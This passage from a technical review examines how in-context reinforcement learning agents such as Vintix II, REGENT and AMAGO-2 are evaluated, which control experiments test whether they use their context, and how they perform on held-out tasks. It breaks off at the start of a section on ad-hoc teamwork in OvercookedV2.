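Some papers measure context in transitions and others in episodes, and the number of transitions per episode varies widely. Vintix II's standard prompt holds 2,500 transitions. The table converts this into episodes using the average episode length in Vintix II's training data, or the fixed length of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah.

| Domain or task | Steps per episode | Episodes in 2,500 transitions |
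|---|---|---|
| Kinetix | about 57 | 44 |
| Meta-World | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | 250 | 10 |
| CityLearn | about 730 | 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 2.5 |

Polubarov and colleagues chose 2,500 transitions to match the 25 demonstrations that REGENT had for each Meta-World test task. The first Vintix received 5,000 transitions. On the training tasks, REGENT had 100 demonstrations, or 10,000 transitions, which is more than Vintix II can take as input.

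REGENT and Vintix II use their 25 demonstrations differently. Vintix II reads all 2,500 transitions at every step. REGENT stores them in a library and, at each step, retrieves and reads only the 19 states closest to the current one. It can draw on a much larger library without a longer context, but it depends on retrieving the right states.

More demonstrations usually help. Polubarov and colleagues varied the prompt from 500 to 4,000 transitions, and Vintix II improved on unseen tasks in Meta-World, Industrial-Benchmark and SinerGym while staying about level elsewhere. REGENT also generally improved with a larger library. For tasks with a discrete set of actions, Sridhar and colleagues proved a bound on how far its return can fall below the demonstrator's:

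gap ≤ min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λd))}

H is the number of steps in an episode, and λ is a constant set to 10. d is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the task's most isolated state to the nearest demonstrated state. Adding demonstrations can only reduce d, so the bound agrees with the trend. But it gives little information about the size of the benefit. In an episode of 100 steps, the second term is smaller than H only when d is below about 0.001, which would require demonstrations covering almost every situation the agent could meet.

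In a cold start, the context length limits how much of its own experience the agent can use. Grigsby and colleagues gave their agent three attempts of 500 steps on each Meta-World task but a context of only 256 steps. About halfway through the second attempt, the agent could no longer read anything from the first. They considered this sufficient because adaptation in Meta-World doesn't need long memory, and their results on the training tasks were good. But a score over three attempts doesn't mean that the agent learned from the data of all three.

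### Episode length and the number of attempts

Vintix, Vintix II and REGENT stop Meta-World episodes after 100 steps, while AMAGO-2 uses the full 500. Polubarov and colleagues shortened the episodes to fit more of them into the context, and they acknowledge that this complicates comparisons with AMAGO-2.

Episode length affects normalised scores even if the agent behaves identically. Suppose a task pays 1 for every step at the goal and a random policy earns nothing. The demonstrator reaches the goal after 40 steps and the agent after 80. In a 100-step episode, they earn 60 and 20, so the agent's normalised score is 0.33. In a 500-step episode, they earn 460 and 420, so its score is 0.91. The agent's success rate is 100% in both cases. A slower agent that needed 150 steps would fail every 100-step episode and succeed in every 500-step episode.

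The rule for scoring repeated attempts can reverse the ranking of two agents. Grigsby and colleagues distinguish a *k-episode* objective, which adds up the returns of all k attempts, from a *k-shot* objective, which counts only the last one. Suppose one agent explores and earns 0, 50 and 100 in three attempts, while another earns 60 each time. The second agent ranks higher under the k-episode objective, by 180 to 150, but the first ranks higher under the k-shot objective, by 100 to 60.

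Both scoring rules are valid, but a k-shot score ignores how well the agent performs while exploring. Grigsby and colleagues had good reason to use one for a set of 27 memory games. They wanted to compare their agent with specialists that already knew which game they were playing, so they didn't count its first attempt. They made the second attempt a new variant of the same game so that the agent had to solve the memory problem rather than recall the earlier solution.

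Some evaluations allow far more practice. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* gives its agent 30 attempts. For comparisons with other agents on training tasks, the first Vintix paper averages 100 episodes after the agent has reached its best performance on each task. This measures how good the agent eventually gets, but not how much practice it needed. Choosing the best point separately for each task also somewhat favours the agent.

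### Baselines in the wrong mode

An agent can also lose a comparison because the test runs it in a mode it wasn't trained for. Vintix was trained on recordings that begin with noise and end with expert behaviour, and its own paper tests it from a cold start. For the comparison on unseen tasks, Polubarov and colleagues instead filled its context with the demonstrator's behaviour. They report that Vintix II, which was also prompted, outperformed Vintix by 63% on the ML45 test tasks and 17% on Bi-DexHands.

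It is hard to tell how much this handicapped Vintix. Its recordings can end with a stretch of noise-free expert behaviour, so a context full of expert actions may not have been entirely new to it. The Algorithm Distillation model of Laskin and colleagues also coped well with near-expert contexts. But the gap between Vintix and Vintix II is much smaller from a cold start. In separate papers, Polubarov and colleagues report average cold-start scores on the five ML45 test tasks of 0.14 for Vintix and 0.18 for Vintix II. This comparison is also imperfect, because the goals moved in one test and not in the other, but most of the reported advantage seems to depend on the prompt.

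Sridhar and colleagues included a mismatched baseline on purpose. They took the JAT model, which had trained without retrieval, and gave it REGENT's retrieved states at test time. It did better than JAT alone but much worse than REGENT. They credit both REGENT's architecture and its training with retrieved states. The architecture may matter more, because REGENT doesn't rely on its transformer alone. It blends the transformer's output with the action from the nearest demonstrated state:

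π = e^(−λd) · π_copy + (1 − e^(−λd)) · π_transformer

Here d is the distance to that nearest state. With λ = 10, copying gets 90% of the weight when d is 0.01 and 5% when d is 0.3. When Sridhar and colleagues removed the blending, REGENT performed like a random agent in unseen environments, even though it had trained with retrieval. A fairer baseline would give JAT the same blending and retrieved states.

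Leaving out a baseline also limits what a test can show. Polubarov and colleagues didn't compare Vintix II with RL² or AMAGO-2, because those agents train by interacting with environments and Vintix II trains on a fixed dataset. That restriction is sensible for comparing training methods, but it means Vintix II's cold-start scores weren't compared with those of any agent that learned to explore through reinforcement learning.

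### What a report has to state

The table compares the Meta-World protocols of four of these agents. No two are the same.

| Agent | Goal between episodes | Steps per episode | What the agent can use at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintix | Moves | 100 | Its own last 8,192 steps |
| Vintix II | Stays | 100 | Its own last 4,096 steps, or 2,500 demonstrated ones |
| REGENT | Moves | 100 | 19 states per step, from 25 to 100 demonstrations |
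| AMAGO-2 | Stays for three episodes | 500 | Its own last 256 steps |

For others to compare a result with their own, a report needs to state:

- whether the agent can observe the goal, and whether the goal and the objects return to the same place after each episode, in the training data as well as in the test;
- every input that differs between tasks, including labels, instructions and separate input layers, and how the researchers scaled observations and rewards;
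- what the context contains at the start, how many transitions and episodes that is, and how much of it the agent reads at each step;
- the length of an episode, the number of attempts, and which attempts count towards the score;
- the mode each baseline trained for, the mode it ran in, and whether its scores come from new runs or from an earlier paper with a different protocol.

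## How can one check that the agent used its context?

A high score on a new task doesn't show whether the agent needed its context. The agent might have ignored the context and acted from habit, used it to identify a training task, or used it to learn the new task. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can run control experiments in which they change the context, the rewards or the training data and compare the agent's behaviour with what each explanation implies.

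| Experiment | If the agent ignores its context | If it identifies a training task | If it learns the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run many episodes from a cold start | Score stays flat | Score rises as far as the stored policies allow | Score can rise to the best possible |
| Empty the context at every step | No change | Score falls | Score falls |
| Swap in another task's context | No change | Agent acts as in the training task closest to the other task | Agent acts as the other task requires |
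| Remove the rewards | No change | Score falls, unless other clues identify the task | Score falls, unless something else shows what to do |

All four experiments can show that an agent uses its context. To distinguish identifying a training task from learning a new one, they also need a test task on which every stored policy does badly.

### Rising curves and perfect first episodes

Only the context changes between the episodes of a cold start, so a steady rise in the score is evidence that the agent uses its context. Vintix's scores rose steadily in all four of its domains. But these were training tasks, and scores could also rise if the agent only used its context to work out which known task it was in.

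Polubarov and colleagues found that Vintix II nearly matched the demonstrator in its first episode on the training tasks in Kinetix, ControlGym, MuJoCo and MetaDrive. An agent that scores 0.97 in its first episode can gain only 0.03 before it reaches the demonstrator's level, so we can't learn much from its later scores about how it uses its context.

The agent may still adapt within the first episode without much effect on that episode's return. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that needed 30 steps to recognise its task would lose only about 3% of its return. Plotting the reward at each step would reveal this adaptation, as would emptying the context at every step.

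A better test hides information the agent needs. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world called FrozenLake-Obscure, where a language model has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The model has four buttons, one for each direction, but each environment assigns them at random and the model isn't told which is which. It works through a series of maps with the same assignment and updates a written hint after each one.

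Reinforcement learning on many such series raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 18% to 45% on the first map and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. On the first map, the model has to use moves to find out what the buttons do, which limits its score. The 31-percentage-point gap between the first and fourth maps is therefore good evidence that the trained model used its hints. The gap isn't evidence of task learning, because there are only 24 ways to assign four buttons and the training set of 50,000 maps almost certainly covered them all.

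### Training that makes the context unnecessary

An agent may ignore its context because it could do nearly as well in training without it. Chen and colleagues analysed this in a very simple task. The context is a pair of numbers, z, which are the rewards for actions 1 and 2. It is (0.6, 0.4) with probability ρ and (0.4, 0.6) otherwise. The policy is

P(action 1 | z) = σ(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The w terms depend on the context and the b terms, or biases, don't.

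When ρ = 0.5, a policy that always takes the same action averages 0.5, while one that follows the context averages 0.6. When ρ = 0.8, always taking action 1 averages 0.56, so following the context adds only 0.04.

Chen and colleagues proved that with balanced tasks (ρ = 0.5), a standard policy-gradient method converges to a policy that follows the context, and the biases stay at zero. With unbalanced tasks, the biases grow in favour of the action that is right more often and can override the context for a long time. In a simulation with ρ = 0.8, they overrode it throughout 800,000 updates.

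This habit fades if the weights can grow without limit, although some bias always remains. With weight decay, it can become permanent. Policies trained with ρ at 0.7 or above, or at 0.3 or below, ended up strongly favouring one action in both contexts. Policies trained with ρ at 0.4 or 0.6 were almost the same as those trained on balanced tasks.

A test with the same imbalance as the training would barely detect the habit of always taking action 1, since it earns 0.56 there, close to the maximum of 0.6. With the proportions reversed (ρ = 0.2), the habit earns 0.44, worse than choosing at random. Laskin and colleagues reversed the proportions in their bandit test, and Algorithm Distillation still adapted. Algorithm Distillation learned by imitating an algorithm that adapts, so a proof about policy-gradient training doesn't directly apply to it.

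### Emptying, swapping and shuffling the context

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) switched off a trained agent's memory. The agent is a language model that performs household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. During training, it writes short lessons about its attempts and stores each one with the observation it came from. When it later retrieves a lesson, it compares that observation with the current situation, then adapts or rejects the lesson before acting. The lessons come from earlier tasks, so they are not a record of the current one.

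In homes with unseen layouts, the agent's success rate averaged 85.9% over six kinds of task. Without its memory, it averaged 83.0%, and with the lessons inserted without revision, it averaged 82.4%. Nearly all of its success therefore came from its weights and its view of the current task.

Even the difference of 2.9 points is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 140 episodes, which would give the difference a standard error of roughly four points. Wu and colleagues also report the same six scores for the agent without memory on the standard layouts as on the unseen ones. Two separate tests would be unlikely to give identical scores, so one row is probably a copy of the other, and the 83.0% may not be a result for the unseen layouts.

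In another test, Wu and colleagues kept each lesson but replaced its stored observation with one from a random lesson. On the standard layouts, the agent then rejected 13.3% of lessons instead of 8.7%, while its success rate fell only from 85.2% to 84.3%. The agent evidently compares the stored situation with its current one, which would have been hard to tell from the success rate alone.

The comparison is not very reliable, though. In a separate test, a language model edited the current situation so that the retrieved lesson no longer applied. In ALFWorld, the agent rejected only 6.4% of these lessons, up from 0.6% before the edit, and it left 37.3% of them unchanged.

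A good way to check whether a control agent uses its context would be to swap demonstrations between two unseen tasks that look alike but need opposite movements, such as locking and unlocking a door in Meta-World. Researchers could place the agent in front of the lock and give it demonstrations of one task or the other. If the agent turned the lock in whichever direction the demonstrations did, it would have to be using them. It also could not be replaying a training task if no training task involved a similar movement.

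Shuffling the context is informative only for some agents. Algorithm Distillation learns from records in which behaviour improves over time, so it should do worse if its context is shuffled. Vintix II trained on randomly ordered transitions, so shuffling should make little difference however well it uses its context. Sridhar and colleagues found that order matters for REGENT, especially in unfamiliar environments such as new Atari games. REGENT's context lists retrieved states from nearest to farthest, so shuffling it also removes the information about which is closest.

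### Swapped labels in language models

The first similar tests on language models changed the labels in the prompt. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave 12 models examples of tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or negative. Replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy. The models had apparently used the examples to recognise the kind of task, then relied on what they had learned in training.

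Pan and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, also replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols. The symbols have no relevant meaning, so a model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of text. Larger models did better, and they improved with more examples. With random labels, where a model can only recognise the task, neither size nor more examples helped much.

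In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while large ones could follow it, so the result of Min and colleagues does not hold for in-context learning in general. But following reversed labels is only modest evidence of learning a new task, since a model can recognise a familiar task and invert its answers.

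### Reward or imitation?

Polubarov and colleagues checked whether Vintix learns from reward by training a second version that never received any. This is fairer than removing the rewards from the finished agent, which might fail just because its input no longer resembles its training data. The version without rewards reached a lower final score, and in Meta-World it also took longer to reach that score.

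Polubarov and colleagues take this as support for in-context reinforcement learning. The result shows that the rewards were useful, but they ran the test on training tasks, where rewards also help identify the task. If a robot arm moves towards a drawer handle and the reward goes up, that helps narrow down which of the 45 tasks it is. An agent that only identifies tasks would therefore also do worse without rewards.

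Prompted evaluation makes it easier to rule out learning from reward. In Vintix II's prompted mode, the context stays fixed while the agent acts, so the agent can't improve by trial and error, and any success comes from the demonstrations and the weights. On Procgen, REGENT's input contains only states and actions, so its success there also reflects imitation rather than learning from reward.

A better test of learning from reward would give the agent poor demonstrations along with their rewards, as Laskin and colleagues did to rule out copying. The task must be new, because on a training task the agent could outperform the demonstrations without learning from reward, by recognising the task and acting as the expert did.

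### Training on experts only

Polubarov and colleagues tested whether the noisy part of Vintix's training records matters by training the same network on expert behaviour only, as in the Expert Distillation control of Laskin and colleagues. From a cold start, this version reached a normalised score of 0.8, while the normal Vintix reached 0.97 in MuJoCo and 0.95 in Meta-World. The comparison apparently used training tasks again.

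In MuJoCo, the expert-only version scored about the same in every episode. In Meta-World its score rose over the episodes, which shows that an agent can improve across episodes even when its training data contains no improvement to imitate. Task identification would explain the rise, since each episode gives the agent more evidence about which of the 45 tasks it is in.

The gap between 0.8 and the higher scores has two possible explanations. Polubarov and colleagues attribute it to the improvement in the training records, which may have taught Vintix to correct itself. But the noise also took the demonstrator into situations that a flawless expert never reaches. A model trained only on experts has no examples of recovering from mistakes, so it might fail for that reason alone.

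Vintix II gives some support to the second explanation. It also trained on noisy records, but with the context in random order and the demonstrator's action as the target at every point. This removes the gradual improvement but keeps the wider range of situations, and Vintix II still came close to the demonstrator on most training tasks. However, it is also larger than Vintix and uses a different training method, so a clean comparison would require shuffling the records for Vintix itself.

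### Copying the nearest demonstration

When the context contains demonstrations, an agent should have to beat simple copying. Sridhar and colleagues built a copying baseline called *retrieve-and-play*. At every step, it searches the demonstrations of the new task for the state closest to the current one and repeats the action the expert took there. It uses no training tasks and no policy network. For Atari, a standard image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers so that the baseline can measure distances between them.

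Raparthy and colleagues also used a lookup table, but theirs applied only to states that appeared in the demonstration. Retrieve-and-play is harder to beat because it always finds an action. It can also recover from disruptions by looking up the nearest state again. In the unseen Procgen games, the environment repeated the agent's previous action 20% of the time, which would ruin a replay of one fixed sequence.

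In unseen environments, this baseline matched or beat two generalist agents, JAT and the multi-trajectory transformer. It also generally improved with more demonstrations. So an agent that scores well when prompted, or improves with longer prompts, may still only be copying.

REGENT consistently scored higher than retrieve-and-play, so its trained transformer contributes to its score. The size of that gain measures the transformer's contribution better than REGENT's total score does, because REGENT also blends in the copied action. Polubarov and colleagues compared Vintix II with REGENT but not with retrieve-and-play, so it is unclear how much of Vintix II's prompted score could come from copying.

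### Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations

One can also fine-tune the agent's weights on the demonstrations instead of putting them in its context. Fine-tuning on a truly new task should help the agent a lot if it can only recall its training tasks, and less if it already learns well from its context. For a fair comparison, fine-tuning and in-context learning must use the same demonstrations.

Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned JAT on the demonstrations that REGENT could retrieve, adjusting either all of JAT's weights or only a small set of added ones. REGENT beat every fine-tuned version without being fine-tuned itself. A new network trained from scratch on the demonstrations also failed in most environments.

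However, retrieve-and-play also beat the fine-tuned versions of JAT, so they were evidently a weak baseline that an agent could beat without learning anything. Fine-tuning REGENT itself is a more informative comparison. It improved REGENT's scores even with only a few demonstrations, so the demonstrations contained useful information that REGENT had not extracted from its context.

### Narrower action distributions

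A model's uncertainty should shrink as it gets more context. To test this in Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues fixed an observation and gave the model either no context or 10, 100 or 500 transitions from the demonstrator. They sampled 100 actions for each prompt. The actions were widely spread when the model had little context and gathered in narrow peaks as it got more.

Polubarov and colleagues describe this as consistent with posterior sampling, the behaviour that Lee and colleagues proved for an exactly fitted model. That reading is fair, but an agent that can only recall its training tasks would produce the same pattern as it ruled them out one by one. The recalling predictor in the one-slope regression example also narrowed its options this way, and it assigned almost all its probability to the wrong slope.

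A useful test of Vintix II would measure whether the peak in its actions on a held-out task lies at the best action for that task or at the best action for a similar training task. Another would prompt the model with 500 transitions from a different task. If the actions narrowed to the same peak, the model would be responding to the length of the prompt rather than its content.

### Comparison with a Bayes-optimal agent

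For simple tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible use of the context. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probability of each task, updates those probabilities correctly and acts to earn the highest expected return. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared such agents with recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, such as estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

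For the prediction tasks, they measured the distance

d = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ KL(πₜ^opt ‖ πₜ^net)

Here K is the number of episodes, πₜ^opt and πₜ^net are the predictions of the Bayes-optimal agent and the network at step t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Bandits can have several equally good policies, so for bandit tasks they compared rewards instead. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

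This is strong evidence that the networks used their context, since no agent could have used it better. Whether it is also evidence of learning depends on the training tasks. In regression, the recalling predictor is Bayes-optimal when tasks come from a fixed list, and ridge regression is Bayes-optimal when slopes come from a normal distribution, so Raventós and colleagues compared their transformers with both. Mikulik and colleagues drew their tasks from continuous ranges, so their networks had no short list of tasks to recall.

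Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They trained a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's and checked whether the translated state gave the same output. Translating from the recurrent network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but translating in the other direction sometimes failed. The recurrent networks probably stored unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses, whereas the optimal agent needs only the number of heads and tails.

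Untrained networks often passed the first half of this test because even a random network tends to map each history to a different internal state. Matching internal states are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs also match.

The method works only for tasks with a known optimal solution, which excludes most robot control. As *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains, a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew how uncertain they were, so even a perfect match with one doesn't show that an agent would notice when a task lies outside everything it trained on.

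### What the network computes

Looking inside a network can show which parts of the context it uses and how. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer method. One set of tasks used a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward, and another used tree-shaped mazes. A random list of ten numbers represented each cell, and each test task used new lists, so the model could not recognise a place from training.

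In new grids, the model performed almost perfectly after the reward had appeared in its context just once. When its context showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the model took a shorter one in over 60% of cases, which copying the route can't explain. A random policy did so in 2% of cases.

The model didn't seem to use either of the textbook methods of reinforcement learning, which are estimating the value of each state and planning a path. In the tree mazes, Fang and Rajan could read reliable values from the network only within two or three steps of the reward. To test for planning, they blocked the model's access, at the moment of decision, to everything in the context about the states between its position and the goal, and the model still chose correctly.

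In the grid, the model seems to use the context to build a map. It works out its own coordinates and the goal's, calculates the angle between them and moves in that direction. So the model does use its context in a task it had never encountered. But every training task was an open grid with the same layout, and the method would probably fail if there were a wall between the agent and the goal.

In the tree mazes, the best move is nearly always back towards the root. A left or right turn is best at only six of the 127 positions in the test maze, which are on the path from the root to the reward. The model marks the transitions on that path as it reads the context. When choosing a move, it checks whether its position is among them, and if not, it goes back towards the root.

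That default resembles the habit in the proof by Chen and colleagues, where one action is right so often that the model can choose it without using the context. When the model started from a position absent from its context, it still did better than standard Q-learning algorithms trained on the same data. Fang and Rajan think the likely reason is a learned preference for certain actions. Anyone who relied on a single average over all starting positions would attribute to the context some success that came from this preference.

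## What have generalist control agents achieved on unseen tasks?

Researchers have run few of these control experiments on large generalist agents, so most of the evidence comes from scores on held-out tasks. The earliest evidence is from Gato, a 2022 DeepMind transformer that imitated experts on games, robot control and other tasks. Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* that Gato needed expert demonstrations or fine-tuning for unseen tasks. The first Algorithm Distillation agents, also from 2022, improved by trial and error on new goals and new bandit problems, but each handled only one narrow family of tasks.

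DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA, 2023) trained by reinforcement learning in a much more varied setting, a vast generated collection of tasks in a simulated 3D world. It adapted to held-out tasks in that world about as quickly as people do. Its body and controls were the same in every task. Grigsby and colleagues cite AdA when noting that this kind of learning takes a lot of variety and that benchmarks with enough of it are hard to build.

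### REGENT and AMAGO-2

REGENT (2024) needs demonstrations to look up, and it did better than simple copying in unseen environments. On the five ML45 test tasks, with 25 demonstrations of each, it came fairly close to the much newer Vintix II, whose normalised return was 8.2% higher. These are good results for imitation, but they don't show whether an agent can work out a new task by trial and error.

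AMAGO-2 (2024) learns by trial and error, but its best-known result is on its training tasks. Grigsby and colleagues trained it on ML45's 45 training tasks and reported its success on the same tasks with new goal positions. Its success rate was more than double that originally reported for RL² with the same amount of training.

Grigsby and colleagues argue that agents hit a "multi-task barrier" long before they have enough training tasks to generalise to new ones. They focus on one cause, the critic, which is the part of the network that estimates future reward. A critic usually trains on the squared error (Q − y)², where Q is its estimate and y is the target. Suppose the estimate is 10% too low in two tasks, one with a target of 10 and one with a target of 1,000. The squared errors are 1 and 10,000, so training mostly improves the estimate for the second task.

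Their solution turns the estimate into a classification problem. The critic predicts a probability for each of B ranges of value, and training minimises

L = −twohot(y) · log Q_B

Here Q_B is the list of predicted probabilities, and twohot(y) splits a weight of 1 between the two ranges closest to the target. The size of this loss depends much less on the scale of the rewards. They changed the policy's training in a similar way, so that the policy imitates past actions that the critic scores above the current policy's average.

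To test this, they trained agents on five Procgen games after multiplying the rewards of one game by 100 and dividing those of another by 10. The standard agent recovered most of its performance in the game with inflated rewards but failed to improve in the other four, while the new version was affected far less. The change makes it more practical to train on many unlabelled tasks, which an in-context learner seems to need, but the result doesn't show that the agent can learn new tasks.

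Tests on unseen material gave modest results. A larger agent trained on all 16 Procgen games did better on its second attempt at an unseen level than on its first, mainly in the games that hide part of the level. This suggests that it used its context, since remembering the layout would help most in those games. Shala and colleagues classify such results as generalisation to parametric variations of the training tasks. Since a second attempt rarely helped in BabyAI, Grigsby and colleagues suggest training the agent next on something like XLand-MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with millions of distinct tasks.

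There is some evidence of success on new named tasks. Shala and colleagues trained their agent, ECET, on the ten training tasks of Meta-World's ML10 and showed it closing a door and sweeping a block into a hole, two of the five test tasks. Training had included opening a door, but closing one required more than repeating that movement. However, ECET controls one robot arm at a time in one benchmark, a much narrower job than Vintix's.

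### Vintix

Polubarov and colleagues trained the first Vintix, a model with 300 million weights, on 87 tasks in four domains. They tested it from a cold start on the held-out tasks of Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, and illustrated the results with one success and one failure from each of these two domains.

In Meta-World, Vintix reached 47% of the demonstrator's normalised score on unlocking a door but did no better than random behaviour on picking an object out of a bin. In Bi-DexHands, it reached 31% on opening a door inward and did worse than random on handling a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that Vintix cannot yet handle significantly new tasks. They find this unsurprising because earlier researchers had used far more tasks even in toy settings. They still consider it promising that the agent improved by trial and error on some tasks.

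The 31% is probably not an example of such improvement, because Vintix held that score consistently instead of improving to reach it. Vintix II later scored 0.3 on the same task, both from a cold start and with demonstrations in its context. Since the score was the same whatever was in the context, both agents were probably repeating a fixed behaviour from training that happens to earn some of the reward.

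### Vintix II

Vintix II has 928 million weights and trained on 209 tasks, with about 710 million recorded steps, roughly three times as many as Vintix. Polubarov and colleagues tested it on 46 held-out tasks, compared with 15 for Vintix. With demonstrations, it reached 102% of the demonstrator's score on new roads in MetaDrive, 100% in ControlGym, 92% in new weather in SinerGym and 78% in new months in CityLearn. (The individual SinerGym scores average 99%, so the 92% looks slightly low.)

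Vintix II's 17% gain over a prompted Vintix on Bi-DexHands still left it at about the level of random behaviour, whether the 17% is a relative gain or a difference in points. Its scores on the five test tasks there have an interquartile mean of only about 0.03, including the 0 for the task it couldn't attempt.

From a cold start, Vintix II matched its prompted results in eight of the ten domains but did worse in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. It had no more training tasks than Vintix in either of these two domains, because all 122 additional tasks came from the six new domains. Its cold-start average on the ML45 test tasks was only slightly higher than that of Vintix, so there is little sign that training on driving, heating buildings or solving 2D puzzles helped it explore new manipulation tasks. The two agents also differ in size, training method and how their goals move, so comparing them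 does not isolate the effect of transfer between domains.

### Scores by kind of novelty

The table groups the 46 test tasks by what was new about them and counts the tasks on which Vintix II scored at least 0.7. Any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7 would give the same counts for the prompted test scores.

| What is new | Domain | Training tasks at 0.7 or above, prompted | Test tasks at 0.7 or above, prompted | Test tasks at 0.7 or above, cold start |
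|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | SinerGym | 22 of 22 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Month | CityLearn | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Road or obstacles | MetaDrive | 16 of 17 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Setpoint | Industrial-Benchmark | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Aircraft, cable or equation | ControlGym | 8 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Manipulation task | Meta-World | 45 of 45 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Physics puzzle | Kinetix | 41 of 42 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
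| Humanoid movement | HumEnv | 5 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Two-handed task | Bi-DexHands | 12 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The prompted agent did well on all 24 tasks where only the weather, month, road or setpoint was new, but on just four of the 19 tasks with a new name and a new objective. From a cold start, the agent did well on 21 of the 24 and one of the 19.

The failures varied in severity. In Kinetix, the five low scores with demonstrations ranged from −0.1 to 0.4, so the agent did clearly better than random behaviour on some puzzles. The three humanoid scores were between 0.0 and 0.2. The lowest score was for closing a door outward in Bi-DexHands, where the agent earned a return of about 390 even with demonstrations, compared with 930 for random behaviour and 1,380 for the demonstrator. An agent has to do something systematically wrong to perform so much worse than random. It may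 have been repeating what it had learned from closing a door inward, its only training task with a door, but it could also have earned such a low return by disturbing a door that was best left alone.

These results suggest that Vintix II can handle new conditions in tasks it was trained on but usually fails at new tasks. An agent that mostly recalls its training tasks would be likely to show this pattern, but other explanations could account for part of it.

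### Other explanations for the pattern

Some of the successful tests required no adaptation. For MetaDrive, Polubarov and colleagues used just three demonstrators for all 21 roads. Two were driving policies trained on randomly generated maps, and the third was a set of hand-written rules for roads with obstacles. Because the training and test roads shared these demonstrators, Vintix II could match them on a new road just by imitating them well. Its score of 102% is evidence of good imitation, but a policy that ignored its context might have done as well.

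CityLearn differs because each month has its own best schedule for storing and using energy. The demonstrator computes that schedule with an optimisation program, which probably requires knowing the month's demand and solar output in advance. Vintix II scored 1.0 on all 20 training months and 0.8 on all four new ones. It could have memorised the conditions of the training months, but not those of the new ones. A prompt with about three runs through the new month could have supplied the missing information, but the score stayed at 0.8. The agent apparently applied a good general rule for managing energy and made little use of the information about that month in the demonstrations.

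In SinerGym, demonstrations helped a lot. For one building type in September, they raised the score in the new mixed weather from −0.1 to 0.7. But the agent also did poorly from a cold start on its training tasks for that building type and month, scoring 0.0 in cool weather and 0.1 in hot weather. With demonstrations, it scored 0.9 in both. The cold-start failure therefore had little to do with the new weather, although readers who saw only the test score could easily mistake it for a failure to generalise.

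The new tasks may also be harder to control. This probably explains much of the result in HumEnv, where Vintix II had not mastered the training tasks either. Even with demonstrations, it scored 0.1 on a headstand and between 0.2 and 0.3 on three tasks about moving or standing still. An agent that can't move properly in familiar tasks will also fail unfamiliar ones, whether or not it can work out what they require.

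The split lists the same HumEnv rotation task under both training and testing. With demonstrations, the agent scored 0.7 on the training version and 0.0 on the test version, with little variation between runs. Two copies of the same task would be unlikely to produce such a gap, so these are almost certainly different movements, one of them mislabelled. If the missing minus sign is the explanation, the agent could rotate in one direction but not the other, even after seeing an expert do it.

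Difficulty explains less of the gap between training and test performance in Kinetix and Bi-DexHands. Vintix II did well on 41 of 42 training puzzles in Kinetix and on 12 of 15 training tasks in Bi-DexHands, so it could control those bodies. Polubarov and colleagues chose the six Kinetix test puzzles partly because they were challenging, which may have widened the gap, but their demonstrators solved them all. The agent also had to infer which shapes mattered, since its observations didn't include the colours. Demonstrations should have made this easier, but the average score was about 0.3 with or without them.

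Perhaps training included too few tasks similar to the failed ones. The number of training tasks in a domain can't be the whole reason, since Kinetix had 42 and ControlGym had nine. The similarity of the closest training tasks probably matters more. The only new puzzle Vintix II solved was a robot-arm task, and it had trained on three other arm tasks. But it scored only 0.4 on balancing a unicycle after training on three unicycle puzzles, and 0.2 on a harder walking puzzle after training on an easier one. Task names are a poor measure of similarity, though, and six puzzles are too few to establish a rule.

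The amount of data doesn't explain the pattern either. SinerGym had about 1.4 million recorded steps per training task, fewer than Kinetix (1.5 million), Bi-DexHands (2.1 million) or HumEnv (3 million), yet the agent did far better on SinerGym's test tasks than on those of the other three.

A fairer comparison would hold out both kinds of task within one domain. Kinetix is well suited to this because researchers could change the weight or size of objects in familiar puzzles and also hold out entire puzzles, while keeping the body and controls the same. If the agent still did much better on the altered puzzles, a difference between domains could not explain the gap.

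### New partners in OvercookedV2

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well in-context learners work with an unfamiliar partner. In OvercookedV2, two agents share a small kitchen and must cook and deliver the right dishes. Each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself. The requested recipe changes after every successful delivery, and delivering the wrong dish reduces the reward.

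From the learner's point of view, a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment's dynamics:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) π(b | o)

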